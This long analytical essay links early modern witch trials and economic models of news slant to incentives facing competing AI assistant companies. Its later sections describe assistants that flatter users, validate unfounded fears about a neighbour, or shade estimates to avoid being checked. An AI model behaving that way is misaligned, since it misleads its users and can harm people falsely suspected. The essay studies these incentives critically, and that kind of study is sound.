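The Reformation could have produced wars and witch trials without churches competing for followers. Catholic and Protestant rulers and churches were trying to impose stricter discipline, and many people expected a final battle between good and evil in which witches would fight for the Devil. A prince who believed this might have fought heretics abroad and burned witches at home even if his own church was secure.

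Several of the German prince-bishops who held the worst hunts seem to have thought this way. Dillinger writes that they considered themselves leaders of Catholic reform and saw the fight against witches as part of this final battle. *Witch-hunts, Discipline and Reformation in Scotland* argues that the Scottish hunts also arose directly from the kind of reformation Scotland had.

War could also have led to witch trials by moving people and ideas around. Voltmer thinks soldiers returning from the Thirty Years' War probably brought stories of witches' gatherings back to Sweden.

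Leeson and Russ dealt with part of this problem. Their decade fixed effects remove any increase in zeal that affected all of Europe equally, and their check with later battles makes it less likely that some countries were simply more zealous for generations. Neither method can account for a burst of zeal that affected one country for a decade or two and led to both battles and trials. Leeson and Russ could reply that zeal alone would have produced many executions in Spain and Italy, where Catholic reform was strong. But inquisitors there had strict rules of evidence, which might explain why executions were few without competition playing any role.

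The theory's account of when the early trials happened is harder to defend, because Voltmer thinks the Reformation probably caused hunts in west-central Europe to die down after 1520 or 1530. One possible answer is that until 1555 the Catholic Church still hoped to destroy Protestantism by force, so it had little need to make itself more attractive. This answer fits the theory's general logic, but it contradicts the prediction that trials would start rising as soon as the churches had to compete.

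### How books and nearby trials spread the practice

Towns may instead have learned to hunt witches from books and from one another. The best-known book was the *Malleus Maleficarum*, or "Hammer of Witches", which the inquisitor Heinrich Kramer published in 1486. It combined the new theory of a Devil-worshipping sect with practical advice for judges. Dillinger thinks Kramer wrote it with Germany in mind, because Kramer assumed that judges had little training and a lot of freedom to use torture.

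People who could not read Latin heard the same ideas in sermons. Judges, commissioners and witnesses also carried the ideas from court to court. Voltmer notes that trials in one territory often led people to demand trials in a neighbouring one that had suffered no particular misfortune.

Figures for 553 towns and cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire partly support this explanation. Leeson and Russ collected the trial and battle records, but here they are used to identify when each city held its first witch trial between 1400 and 1650. About a quarter of the cities held at least one. The odds of a first trial (the chance of one divided by the chance of none) were about 30 percent higher when printers had produced 2.8 editions of Kramer's book in the previous ten years, rather than the average of 1.1. Cities were also more likely to hold a first trial after trials nearby, or if they had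 more trading partners. Unusual temperatures and rainfall made no clear difference.

A city was more likely to hold its first trial after a decade with many confessional battles in general, but less likely if those battles were nearby. This is a problem for the strong form of the competition theory, because if trials were advertisements aimed at contested places, nearby battles should have made them more likely. The result is easier to explain if new religious ideas encouraged both the wars and the trials.

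The theory can still be defended. A city with an army outside its walls may have been unable to hold trials, however much its rulers wanted to impress people. The figures cover only the start of witch-hunting in each city, so a single trial counts as much as the beginning of a hunt that killed hundreds, whereas Leeson and Russ were mainly trying to explain how many people were tried. The figures also leave out villages and small towns, where some of the worst hunts took place.

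The evidence about printing has weaknesses too. The number of recent editions was the same for every city in a given year, so anything else that changed over time could explain the result. The general count of recent battles has the same problem. Distance from the book's printers also made no difference to when cities started holding trials, although one might expect nearby cities to have started first if the book itself mattered. This could be because books travel easily. However, the printers do not seem to have been responding to local demand for trials, since only five of the nine cities that printed the book held any.

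Learning is also difficult to distinguish from competition. The Protestants of Wertheim, for instance, may simply have concluded from the trials in Bamberg and Würzburg that witches were a serious danger. One test would be to compare how towns responded to trials held by their own church with how they responded to trials held by its rival. If competition mattered, the rival's trials should have had more influence. Leeson and Russ's regressions don't include this comparison, and neither do the figures for the 553 cities.

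### Church factions and good harvests in Scotland

Scotland tried more people per head than any country in the records except Switzerland, and its main religious struggle was within Protestantism. Presbyterians, who wanted a church without bishops, resisted the Crown's repeated attempts to put bishops in charge of the Church of Scotland.

Kulkarni and Pfaff (2022), in *Church Politics, Sectarianism, and Judicial Terror*, compared this conflict with yearly accusations of witchcraft from 1563 to 1736. They found that when Presbyterians were excluded from power, they persecuted suspected witches substantially more. This supports the idea that rivalry between religious groups could increase persecution. But Kulkarni and Pfaff interpret the persecution as part of a struggle with the state, in which a group that had lost political power used religious discipline as a counterweight to the Crown.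 This differs from trying to attract undecided believers, although a faction could have done both.

Money also mattered. *The Political and Economic Role of Elites in Persecution* (Christian, 2019), an economics paper, studied 3,098 suspects in 34 Scottish counties between 1563 and 1727. Local landowners, merchants and officials had to gather evidence, get permission from Edinburgh and pay for the trial. In Aberdeen in 1596, imprisoning one suspect cost £20 in Scottish money, or 120 days' wages for a labourer. Most suspects were too poor to pay the costs themselves.

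If money was the obstacle, trials should have increased in good years, and they did. Warmth generally improved harvests in Scotland, and when the average temperature over five years was one standard deviation higher, the chance that a county held a trial in a given year rose by about 4 percentage points, from an average of 10 percent. Higher prices for wool and herring, which the elites could tax, also predicted more trials, but higher prices for oats, which peasants mostly grew to eat, did not. Future temperatures had no significant relationship with current trials, as one would expect if the weather was affecting the trials. The results were less consistent for the number of trials than for whether a county held any.

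This is the opposite of Oster's finding that colder weather went with more trials. Both could be true if bad weather made people want trials and good weather helped the authorities pay for them. Scotland had unusually strong central control over witchcraft cases, so the Scottish pattern may not apply to Germany.

Christian sees no contradiction with Leeson and Russ, because religious competition and funding could both have mattered. Even where churches stood to gain from trials, somebody had to be able to afford them.

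The events of 1661 and 1662 fit several explanations. Courts prosecuted 612 people in those two years, after two trials in 1660. The end of the English occupation had just returned control over prosecutions to local elites. The Crown was also removing the Covenanters, a radical Presbyterian movement, from power, which is when Kulkarni and Pfaff would expect more persecution.

There is some doubt about how much the churches contributed to the trials. Christian gives church officials a very limited role because the trials were secular. In Fife, however, local church courts investigated the first accusations, and the clergy's power to keep suspects isolated and awake was crucial in getting confessions. Churches had often done much of the work of investigating suspects and getting confessions before a secular court passed sentence.

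### Missing records

The surviving records cover some countries far better than others. Leeson and Russ count 90 people tried in Denmark, where Voltmer estimates about 1,000 executions. They count 219 in Luxembourg, where Voltmer gives around 3,000 trials. The old duchy was larger than the modern country, but adding every Belgian case brings the total to only 1,106. The German records may also overrepresent the Rhineland, which regional historians have studied closely.

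This matters less than it might seem for the more cautious estimate. Suppose a country's records always capture the same share of its trials, *s*. If the true number of people tried is *N*, then:

ln(*s* × *N*) = ln(*s*) + ln(*N*)

The missing records lower every decade's figure by the same amount, which country fixed effects remove. Denmark could therefore have lost nine-tenths of its records without changing the estimated effect of a battle.

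The method fails if the share changed from decade to decade, and it surely did. If wars destroyed archives, the decades with the most battles would seem to have had fewer trials than they did, and the real effect would be larger than the estimate. If historians have searched hardest for trials in famous periods of religious war, the estimate would be too large. Nobody knows which problem is bigger.

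### What survives of the theory

No later study has shown that the basic association between battles and trials is mistaken, but the evidence does not justify calling religious competition the main cause of the trials.

A narrower version of the theory has better support. People who needed public backing sometimes won it by prosecuting those whom the public already feared. This did not require rival churches or a public that was able to leave. In Reutlingen, competition among politicians for the same council seats was enough. This version is also more relevant to companies that sell AI assistants, which compete for users but not over religion.

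Rivalry did not make persecution inevitable. The Calvinist Palatinate executed nobody, even though it had Catholic and Lutheran neighbours, including Trier, which executed about 700 people.

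## What restrained witch trials where people demanded them

The Palatinate was less unusual than the great hunts make it seem. Rowlands (2003) argues in *Witchcraft narratives in Germany* that large hunts may have been the exception, despite the widespread belief in witches and the laws against them. There was usually some obstacle between a suspicion and an execution, such as a rule about evidence, a higher court, or a penalty for false accusations.

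### Rothenburg and the risk of accusing someone

Rothenburg ob der Tauber was a small Lutheran city that answered only to the emperor and ruled 118 villages around it. It lay about 48 kilometres from Würzburg, where the bishop executed hundreds of people in the late 1620s. Between about 1561 and 1652, Rothenburg's council dealt with 41 people who were called witches or claimed to be. It banished nine of them and executed one, Magdalena Dürr, who had also confessed to killing her baby.

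The Carolina, the Empire's criminal code of 1532, allowed a court to torture a suspect only if there was already good evidence against her. Many courts ignored this limit because they considered witchcraft an exceptional crime, but Rothenburg's council observed it. Its lawyers gave weight to a bad reputation only if someone could trace the rumour to honourable people who were not the suspect's enemies, and witnesses almost never could. One person's claim to have seen others at a witches' gathering was not enough to prosecute them. A suspect who did not confess under torture had cleared herself unless new evidence appeared.

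The council sometimes fell short of these standards. In 1563 it tortured a mother and daughter at their first interrogation. But it tortured only nine of the 41 people. One of its lawyers wrote in 1652 that it was better to free a hundred guilty people than to execute one innocent person, because God would punish the guilty anyway.

Accusers also took a serious risk. In 1561 a villager named Hans Lautenbach told his drinking companions that a witch had pressed on him in his sleep, and hinted that she was his neighbour Barbara Brosam. Brosam and her husband sued for slander. The council jailed both sides, questioned the neighbours and brought Lautenbach face to face with the husband, after which Lautenbach admitted he had made up the story because Brosam had insulted him. The council put him in the pillory and banished him for life, along with his brother-in-law, who had repeated the accusation.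 Villagers knew that voicing a suspicion publicly could bring such punishment, and witnesses typically said they had heard rumours but knew nothing bad about the suspect themselves.

The question "When will the burning start here?" came from outsiders. In August 1629, Catholic cavalrymen staying in the villages heard a baker's apprentice call fifteen-year-old Margaretha Harter a witch because she had spilled water on him. They seized her, threatened to crush her thumbs with their pistols and made her name other women. Then they led her through two villages with a rope around her neck. The village men said that the case belonged with the proper authorities, and those the council questioned would not support the charge against the main suspect. Harter eventually withdrew her story. The council had almost no power over the soldiers who had forced the false accusation from her, so it punished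 Harter instead and had her flogged and banished for slander.

Rothenburg is therefore a limited example of resisting public demand, because its council faced little of it. Nobody there is known to have petitioned for a witch hunt, as the people of Wertheim did in 1628. Rowlands thinks that people made few accusations partly because the council seldom convicted anyone, and that the council could stay cautious because people seldom pressed it to do more.

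Religious rivalry may even have encouraged this caution. In 1627 a thirteen-year-old named Margaretha Hörber said she had flown to witches' dances. The council arrested her, mainly because it feared a local Catholic official would otherwise send her to Würzburg. It gave her religious instruction, released her after nine months and prosecuted none of the 22 people she had named. Rowlands suggests the councillors may have wanted to contrast Lutheran moderation with Catholic severity. If so, a church could compete by holding fewer trials than its rival, the opposite of what the competition theory predicts.

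### Higher courts and taxes in France

In France, the main restraint was a higher court that could overturn a local one. *Taxes, Lawyers, and the Decline of Witch Trials in France* (Johnson and Koyama, 2014) argues that local judges often bent the rules of evidence because the people around them wanted trials. Each trial also frightened people in neighbouring regions. Local judges had little reason to care about that, but a central court did because it was responsible for order in all the regions.

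The two economists express this in a simple model with two regions. Public demand for trials in each region is θ + βs, where θ is the fear that would exist anyway, s is how far the court in the other region departs from the rules, and β, between 0 and 1, is how strongly fear spreads. Departing from the rules also has a cost, γ, because trials are expensive and can cause disorder. If each local court considers only its own region, both end up with the same departure:

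s = θ / (1 + γ − β)

Suppose θ and γ both equal 1. If fear does not spread (β = 0), each court's departure is 0.5. If β is 0.5, the departure rises to about 0.67 because each court responds to fear the other helped create. A central court that takes both regions into account chooses a smaller departure.

Johnson and Koyama had no direct measure of how well French courts followed the law, so they used witch trials as a sign that judges were ignoring it. They expected trials to become rarer as the state collected more tax, because collecting taxes required courts that applied the same rules everywhere. Their data cover more than 2,000 trials in 21 regions over three periods between 1550 and 1699. The number of regions with trials fell from 12 in the first period to 7 in the second and 3 in the third.

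They then compared each region with itself over time, adjusting for the size of its cities and for changes that affected all of France. When tax revenue per person was one standard deviation higher, the expected number of trials was about 58 percent lower. A region with the average of 36 trials per period would be expected to have about 15 instead.

This estimate is uncertain because it relies on 42 observations from 14 regions and was significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than usual. A second set of tax records gave reductions of 33 to 71 percent, depending on whether the regression adjusted for nationwide changes, and the smaller figure was not statistically significant.

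Court records provide more direct evidence. The Parlement of Paris, France's highest court, approved only 74 of the 249 death sentences for witchcraft that reached it before 1600, and fewer than 5 percent between 1611 and 1640. Much of this restraint came before the main direct tax rose steeply after 1635, so the court did not need a richer state to overrule local judges. This supports the argument about courts more strongly than the argument about taxes.

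Royal ministers could intervene too. In 1670 a young weaver named Bacqué toured about 30 villages in south-western France with two members of a regional court. Villagers filed past him so he could say which of them were witches, and he identified 6,210 people. Jean-Baptiste Colbert, Louis XIV's finance minister, had Bacqué sent to the Bastille and cancelled the prosecutions. The royal edict gave disorder and injustice as the reasons and did not deny that witches existed.

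Leeson and Russ considered state power unimportant compared with religious competition. Their study conflicts less with the French one than The Economist's *Toil and trouble* suggested when it presented their paper as casting doubt on the French result. Leeson and Russ compared whole countries, which cannot show whether trials declined in the French regions where the state grew stronger. In their data, too, lower tax revenue went with more trials, at least before they adjusted for population.

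But a powerful central government did not always restrain trials. Scotland had severe hunts even though its local elites needed permission from Edinburgh. Johnson and Koyama point out that Scottish officials often tortured suspects without the required warrant, so Edinburgh had less control in practice than it had in law.

The hunt of 1609 in Labourd, in the French Basque country, is harder to reconcile with their argument. They blame it on the local freedom of Pierre de Lancre, a magistrate from Bordeaux. But Henningsen (2020), in *Enciclopedia de la brujería*, writes that the king sent de Lancre there after two nobles complained about witches, and gave him the power to torture suspects and pass summary death sentences. In this case, the Crown itself removed the usual safeguards.

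Accounts also differ on how the hunt ended. Johnson and Koyama say that the authorities recalled de Lancre after a churchman appealed to the king and the high court in Bordeaux, while Henningsen says that the judges left a month early because they had other duties. The number of deaths is also uncertain. De Lancre's book confirms 11 executions, but other estimates are 70 or more than 80.

### The Spanish Inquisition's rules of evidence

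By December 1608 the panic in Labourd had spread to two villages across the Spanish border. People on the Spanish side had wanted witches prosecuted for generations. Villagers in the Pyrenees sometimes took up parish collections to pay for a commissioner from the Royal Council of Navarre, a secular court. In 1525 and 1526 one of the council's judges toured the valleys with 25 soldiers and an executioner. He examined a group of 400 people and picked out 12 who supposedly had the Devil's mark.

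The Spanish Inquisition was more cautious. In 1526 its governing council, the Suprema, told inquisitors in Navarre to find out whether an alleged crime had really happened and whether it had a natural explanation. In December it added stricter rules:

- Inquisitors could not arrest someone solely because other accused witches had named them.
- They had to consider whether a secular court had already tortured the prisoner.
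- They had to ask other members of the household whether the suspect had been at home on the night of the supposed gathering.

The first rule was probably the most important, because it blocked the chains of accusations behind the largest hunts. An inquisitor could also lose his job for breaking the rules. According to Catholic World Report, the Inquisition removed one who had burned seven women in Barcelona in 1549, and it freed his remaining prisoners.

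The safeguards failed during the Basque panic. Two of the three inquisitors at Logroño, influenced by ideas from France, became convinced that they had found a secret sect, and in 1610 their court condemned 11 people to be burned. The third inquisitor, Alonso de Salazar Frías, objected. In 1611 he toured the region with an edict of grace, which offered pardon to people who confessed. Hundreds came forward, most of them children. Salazar compared their stories and looked for physical evidence, but found no proof that any witchcraft had occurred.

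He also thought publicity was creating the cases, and wrote that there were "neither witches nor bewitched until they were talked and written about". Events in five towns in the Bidasoa valley support him. Henningsen writes that nobody there responded to the Inquisition's call for witches to come forward. Then an inquisitor had the priests preach against witches and describe their rites in detail, and people began to confess. The authorities could therefore create demand for prosecutions as well as respond to it.

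In 1614 the Suprema issued new instructions, largely written by Salazar, and the Inquisition permanently stopped burning witches. The Royal Council of Navarre also exiled several officials who had hunted witches, for abusing their power.

Leeson and Russ instead attribute Spain's few trials to the Church's lack of competitors there. The two explanations are compatible, since a church that is not afraid of losing followers is freer to disappoint them. But the lack of competition cannot explain what happened in Catalonia, where local secular courts held many of the trials. One estimate is 400 victims there between 1618 and 1622 alone, and an Inquisition report from 1620 put executions at more than 1,000.

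Catalonia was as firmly Catholic as Navarre, and both bordered France, where Protestantism was legal. They differed most clearly in who judged the accused. Rules of evidence therefore explain the Inquisition's few executions better than weak competition does, although weak competition may have made the rules easier to keep.

### How outsiders stopped the Bamberg trials

Bamberg had the same criminal code as Rothenburg, the Carolina, but ignored its limits on torture. After a frost destroyed crops in May 1626, people blamed witches and petitioned the prince-bishop to act against them. He set up a special commission that tortured suspects, and he threatened critics of the trials with whipping and banishment. The commission arrested almost anyone its prisoners named, including officials and members of rich families. This made the hunt larger, but it also meant that some victims had relatives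 with enough money and influence to complain to the emperor, Ferdinand II.

At first their complaints achieved little. Emperor Ferdinand ordered the release of the wife and daughter of Georg Haan, an official who had opposed earlier trials, but the commission executed them and later executed Haan too. In 1630 Ferdinand tried to save Dorothea Flock, whose husband had fled to Nuremberg, but the commission learned that an imperial order was on its way and killed her before the order arrived.

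The case caused an outcry when the Empire's princes met at Regensburg that September, and an investigation by the emperor's court prevented new trials. Recorded cases fell from 167 in 1629 to 54 in 1630. In 1631 Ferdinand put Anton Winter, an opponent of witch-hunting, in charge of the commission. The bishop fled, and the commission released its remaining prisoners. The approach of Swedish troops in 1632 ended the hunt permanently.

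Appeals to a higher authority worked in Bamberg only once the emperor could replace the people running the trials. The churches were still rivals then. The Swedish army was Protestant, and the Peace of Westphalia was 16 years away. Outside intervention could therefore stop a hunt while competition continued, and rules for AI products would also have to work under competition. Executions did not always stop when the rivalry ended. Rothenburg executed two more people for witchcraft, in 1673 and 1692, though two cases are too few to establish a trend.

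## When competition rewards confirming people's fears

Competition between churches may have encouraged witch trials in Wertheim and restraint in Rothenburg. Economists have found similarly mixed effects in the news business, where companies also compete for people with existing beliefs. Whether competition makes the news more accurate depends largely on what readers want and whether they later find out the truth.

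### Newspapers whose readers like to be agreed with

*The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) assumes that readers enjoy news that fits their beliefs. A newspaper can please them without printing anything false by choosing which facts to leave out. If unemployment rises from 6.1 to 6.3 percent, one newspaper can write about a coming recession and print a photograph of people queuing for benefits, while another can call the rise tiny and quote an optimistic investment strategist.

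Readers in the model also dislike slant for its own sake, because it makes the facts harder to work out. Their satisfaction with a paper is:

value of news − *a* × (slant)² − *c* × (report − belief)² − price

Here *a* measures how much they dislike slant and *c* how much they like confirmation. The report that pleases them most is a weighted average of what they believe and what the data show:

report = (*c* × belief + *a* × data) / (*a* + *c*)

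Suppose readers believe burglaries rose by 20 percent, while police figures show 4 percent. If *a* and *c* are equal, the newspaper will give the impression of a 12 percent rise. If *a* is three times *c*, it will give the impression of an 8 percent rise.

A newspaper with no rivals chooses this slant because it can charge the most for the report that readers enjoy most. When a second newspaper enters, the price falls but the slant stays the same. Neither can win readers by being more accurate, because readers prefer the slanted version, and adding more newspapers does not reduce the slant. One of Mullainathan and Shleifer's examples is news about a government prosecuting members of a disliked group, which most readers may be glad to see.

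When readers' beliefs differ, competition makes the slant worse. Suppose their beliefs are spread evenly from −1 to 1. A single newspaper that serves everyone slants towards the middle, at 0. Two competing papers slant towards −1.5 and 1.5, beyond the beliefs of even their most extreme readers. They do this because similar papers have to undercut each other's prices, while papers that are far apart can charge more. But a careful reader who buys both can recover most of the facts, since each paper prints what the other leaves out. Mullainathan and Shleifer therefore conclude that differences in readers' beliefs do more for accuracy than competition.

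This safeguard is weaker for assistants because they can write a different answer for each user, while a newspaper prints the same edition for everybody. Two rival assistants don't have to divide the market between frightened people and calm ones, because each can agree with both. If the woman with the sick dog asked a second assistant about her neighbour, it might repeat her suspicion. The closer comparison is probably the case in which all readers share a belief and competition changes only the price.

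All of this depends on readers wanting confirmation. Mullainathan and Shleifer also considered readers who want only information. In that case, neither a single newspaper nor two competing ones would slant the news.

### Readers who want only the truth

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, showed that newspapers can slant their reporting even when readers care only about accuracy. Readers usually cannot tell how good a newspaper's information is, so they judge the newspaper by what it prints. Someone who believes cold fusion is impossible will reasonably trust a newspaper less if it announces cold fusion. A newspaper that wants to seem reliable may therefore withhold a surprising story that it believes is true.

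As an example with invented numbers, suppose readers think there is a 70 percent chance that a suspect is guilty, and never learn the answer. An excellent paper always knows the truth, so over 100 such cases it would report guilt 70 times. An ordinary paper is right 80 percent of the time. If it is honest, it will report guilt 62 times, in 56 cases where the suspect is guilty and 6 where he is innocent. Readers would then treat a report of innocence as a sign of an ordinary paper. To avoid this, the ordinary paper also has to report guilt 70 times, which means misreporting 8 of the 38 cases in which its evidence pointed to innocence, or about 21 percent.

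This can leave everyone worse off. When excellent newspapers are rare, requiring all newspapers to be honest could raise their profits without hurting readers. But if only one newspaper became honest, it would look worse than its rivals.

Papers have less reason to misreport if readers may later discover the truth, because a false report then damages the paper's reputation. In the model, misreporting falls and eventually stops as discovery becomes more likely. Competitors help because each has its own reputation to protect and will report the truth about a story that another paper got wrong. Bias therefore falls as the number of independent papers grows. If one company owns all the papers, they confirm each other's errors, and adding more papers doesn't reduce bias.

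Gentzkow and Shapiro offer some evidence for this. When weather forecasters give a 20 percent chance of rain, it rains about 20 percent of the time, and everyone finds out the next day whether it rained. Sports editors at *The New York Times* did not generally favour New York's two football teams when predicting results between 1994 and 2000, although local fans would presumably have welcomed it. Before the 2000 presidential election, television news treated the two candidates more equally in places with more competition between stations.

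They also describe newspaper editors in the American South in the 1930s who personally opposed lynching but almost always condoned it in their editorials, because their papers depended on local goodwill. Learning the facts later could have done little to discourage this, since an editorial that excuses a killing makes no prediction that can turn out to be wrong.

A blood test might show the dog's owner within days whether the dog swallowed poison, but not who put it there. Competition should therefore do more to keep an assistant accurate about whether the dog was poisoned than about whether the neighbour did it. Her conversation is also private, so a rival AI company never sees a false answer unless she shows it to that company's assistant, whereas journalists can read a rival newspaper's false story and contradict it.

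### When people don't bother to check

People learn the truth only if somebody looks for it, and often nobody has much reason to. Glaeser (2005) argued in *The Political Economy of Hatred* that the stories politicians spread about a minority's crimes work through repetition rather than truth.

In his model the minority may or may not be dangerous. Voters who hear a warning cannot tell whether it is real or a politician invented it, unless they pay to investigate. They can also pay to avoid the minority, for example by moving house or shopping elsewhere. Investigating helps a voter only if it saves her the cost of avoiding harmless people:

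gain from investigating = chance that the warning is false × cost of avoidance

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the minority is dangerous, in which case everyone hears a real warning. If the minority is harmless, there is a 20 percent chance that a politician invents a warning. Out of 100 cases, voters would hear 10 real warnings and 18 false ones, so about 64 percent of warnings would be false. If avoiding the minority costs a voter £50, she will pay at most about £32 to find out the truth. If avoiding the minority costs her almost nothing, she won't check, even though the warning is probably false. Knowing the truth might help her vote better, but that gives her little reason to check because her one vote will not decide the election.

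Politicians tell these stories when their policies would hurt the minority, because voters who fear the minority will prefer those policies. Opponents of redistribution spread hatred of poor minorities, while supporters spread hatred of rich ones. Glaeser finds that politicians spread more hatred when stories are easy to spread and hard to check, and when the victims have few votes. Regular contact between the groups can help because it gives people a reason and a way to learn the truth. He compares the voters' side of his model to the economist Mui's 1999 model of witch hunts.

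AI companies gain nothing from harm to a user's neighbour, so the politicians' motive does not apply well to them, but their users do face the voters' problem. The dog's owner can easily avoid her neighbour, so she has little to gain from learning that he is innocent. The neighbour has a great deal to gain from her learning it, but he is not part of the conversation.

### A game with two assistants

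A more hopeful theory starts with people who do pay attention to results. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a doctor choosing between assistants made by rival drug companies, each of which wants her to prescribe its own drugs. She tries them all and keeps the one that leads to the best treatment, so a company has to make its assistant useful to be chosen. In equilibrium, where no company can do better by changing its assistant, she does nearly as well as she would with an assistant that fully shared her aims.

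This works only if the companies' biases differ enough to cancel out, as when each company favours a different drug. If every company gained from keeping users worried, for instance, nothing would cancel that bias.

In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, a follow-up with many users, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) found that companies serve each user well if they can tailor their assistants to individuals, but may not if everybody gets the same one. If newspaper readers like confirmation, tailoring would have the opposite effect, since each paper could flatter every reader separately. The results differ because Collina and colleagues assume that users pick whichever assistant is best for their decisions, while Mullainathan and Shleifer assume that readers partly choose what they enjoy.

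Real users are probably a mixture, and a simple game with made-up numbers illustrates why that matters. Two companies compete for 100 users who have some fear. Each company has its assistant either validate the fear or check it against the evidence. A share *s* of the users choose an assistant by how its answer feels, and the rest by how the answer turned out. If both companies do the same thing, each gets 50 users. If they differ, the one that validates gets 100*s* users and the one that checks gets the rest.

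Validating also has an expected cost *L* to the company, from lawsuits or a damaged reputation. *L* is measured in users, so a cost of 10 is as bad for the company as losing ten of them. With *s* at 0.7 and *L* at 10, the first company's result, in users minus cost, is:

| First company | Second company checks | Second company validates |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | 50 | 30 |
| Validates | 60 | 40 |

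Each company does better by validating, whatever the other does, so both validate and each ends up with 40. If both had checked, each would have had 50. Neither has gained any users by validating, and the users are getting worse answers.

More generally, if the rival checks, validating raises a company's users from 50 to 100*s*. If the rival validates, it raises them from 100(1 − *s*) to 50. The gain is 100*s* − 50 in both cases, so validating pays when:

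100*s* − 50 > *L*

With *s* at 0.7, the gain is 20 users, and both companies validate unless *L* is more than 20. If *s* is below 0.5, checking wins more users even when *L* is 0, so the same competition rewards accuracy.

Nobody knows the real value of *s* for frightened users. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 54.6 percent of 500 people chose a sycophantic assistant over a neutral and a challenging one, but they chose before seeing how any advice turned out. If *s* were 0.546, validating would gain a company fewer than five users, so even a small cost would make it unprofitable.

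The game probably exaggerates the role of competition, because it fixes the number of users at 100. A company with no rivals would have all of them, so it would gain nothing by validating their fears and would check them instead. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, a newspaper slants the news even without a rival, because it can charge readers more for a paper they enjoy. An AI company without rivals might also validate fears if that led people to use its product more or pay for a subscription.

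The game also holds *s* constant, although people learn from experience. Someone who accused a neighbour on an assistant's advice and turned out to be wrong may choose more carefully next time. *L* includes only what the company pays, so it leaves out the harm to the neighbour unless somebody makes the company pay for that too.

### Agreement that nobody rewards

In the cases discussed so far, agreeing with users benefits the company because people like it or take it as a sign of quality. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) describes another way an assistant can become sycophantic, even if agreeing with users earns the company nothing.

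A company advertises its model's best results, such as high scores in graduate-level mathematics. A user with a tax question does not know whether the model is equally reliable on tax, so she judges it partly by the answer she gets. The company wants the model to seem as good as advertised, because she will leave if she concludes that it isn't.

The company's basic incentive is to make the model disagree with the user. A well-informed source trusts its own evidence, so its answers often differ a lot from what people expected. A poorly informed source has less evidence and should stay closer to the common expectation. A weak model can therefore look better by exaggerating, which in this theory means moving its answer further from the user's belief than its evidence justifies.

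If a homeowner fears a £10,000 bill for her roof and the model's honest estimate is £7,000, a sycophantic answer might be £8,500, while one that exaggerates the model's disagreement with her might be £5,500. Exaggeration can therefore give someone who is already frightened too much reassurance.

Checking changes the incentive, because a weak model's answers tend to be further from the truth and a check is likely to reveal that the model is weak. If users check all answers equally often, the company still exaggerates, but less. In Cheng and Reshidi's example, the model is much less reliable on the user's topic than advertised. By their formula, it stretches the distance between its answer and the user's belief by about 80 percent with no checking, 19 percent if users check a quarter of answers, and about 6 percent if they check every answer.

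But people often accept an answer they expected and check one that surprises them. The homeowner might not question £8,500, but might ring a builder if the assistant told her £5,500. The company can avoid checks by keeping answers close to what users already believe. In the same example, if users never check an answer that exactly matches their belief, and check up to a quarter of the most surprising ones, the company's best policy is sycophantic for about 85 percent of the model's assessments.

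If this is right, a company could remove every reward for agreement from its training and still have a reason to make its assistant sycophantic. More checking would not make the assistant honest either, because if all answers were checked equally, it would exaggerate instead. But the sycophancy fades as the model's reliability on the topic approaches what the company advertises.

These results describe what a company's best policy would be. Cheng and Reshidi did not measure how often users check surprising answers or observe any company following such a policy. Their model also has only one company, and competitors matter only as the reason it cares about its reputation, so the model does not show that more competitors would make sycophancy worse.

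The theory applies best to questions about how much or how likely. Whether the neighbour poisoned the dog is a yes-or-no question, the kind Gentzkow and Shapiro analysed. For such questions, a source can look reliable by agreeing with the user, even if she checks all answers equally.

### Conditions that make rivalry harmful

The models disagree about competition mainly because they make different assumptions about users and about how errors come to light. Rivalry is most likely to increase distortion under these conditions:

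- Most of the people who are willing to switch choose by how an answer feels. This is more likely when they have to choose before they can see the result.
- The company pays little for a bad answer. The person harmed may not be a customer, or the harm may come too late for anyone to connect it to a chat.
- Users seldom learn the truth. A wrong guess about a rash will usually become obvious, while a false suspicion about a colleague can last for years.
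- Rivals do not expose each other's mistakes. A second opinion helps only if the user asks for one and the second assistant is not just as eager to agree.
- Users check unwelcome answers more carefully than the ones they expected.

In the two-company game, competition is harmful if users choose an assistant by feeling and confirming their fears costs the company little. Those two conditions are enough, and the others remove ways competition might have corrected the errors.

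### Whether fear attracts attention

Companies would gain little by amplifying fears if frightening material put people off. Data from the website Upworthy provide an unusually large test of whether it does. The site randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story and counted the clicks.

*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments from 2013 to 2015, in which visitors saw headlines more than 205 million times. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click rate by 2.3 percent. That is a small absolute change, from an average of about 139 clicks per 10,000 views to about 142. Each positive word lowered the rate by 1 percent.

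Negative words in general raised the odds of a click, but words associated with fear lowered them. When the share of fear words in a headline was one standard deviation higher, the odds fell by 0.7 percent, although the researchers had predicted an increase. Words associated with sadness raised the odds by 0.7 percent, and the result for anger was inconclusive.

Earlier studies had linked fear and anger to what people share online. Robertson and colleagues suggest that sharing differs from reading because it is public, and people may do it partly to show which side they are on. Reading and talking with an assistant are both private, so clicks are a better comparison than shares.

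This is evidence against the simple idea that fear sells. It is weaker evidence about people who are already afraid, because Upworthy showed its headlines to visitors at random and the data do not show what any of them feared. A headline about poisoned pets might put off most readers but attract someone whose dog is ill. The researchers also identified fear by counting words from a list, so they could have missed frightening headlines that used none of those words.

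Research on social media found a different result. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. At the time, Twitter ranked posts by how likely each user was to respond to them or linger over them. The researchers collected the first ten posts this ranking would have shown each user and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. They then asked the user about each post without saying which list it came from.

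The posts that Twitter's ranking selected expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more anxiety (0.23). The political posts were also more hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24). Readers felt somewhat more anxious after reading the selected posts (0.12).

Yet people did not particularly want these posts. Overall, they rated the ranked posts only slightly higher than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, and they rated the ranked political posts lower, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. The same person can therefore respond to angry posts while scrolling and say she would rather see fewer of them when asked. In the two-company game, the size of *s* may depend partly on whether a company watches what people do or asks them what they want.

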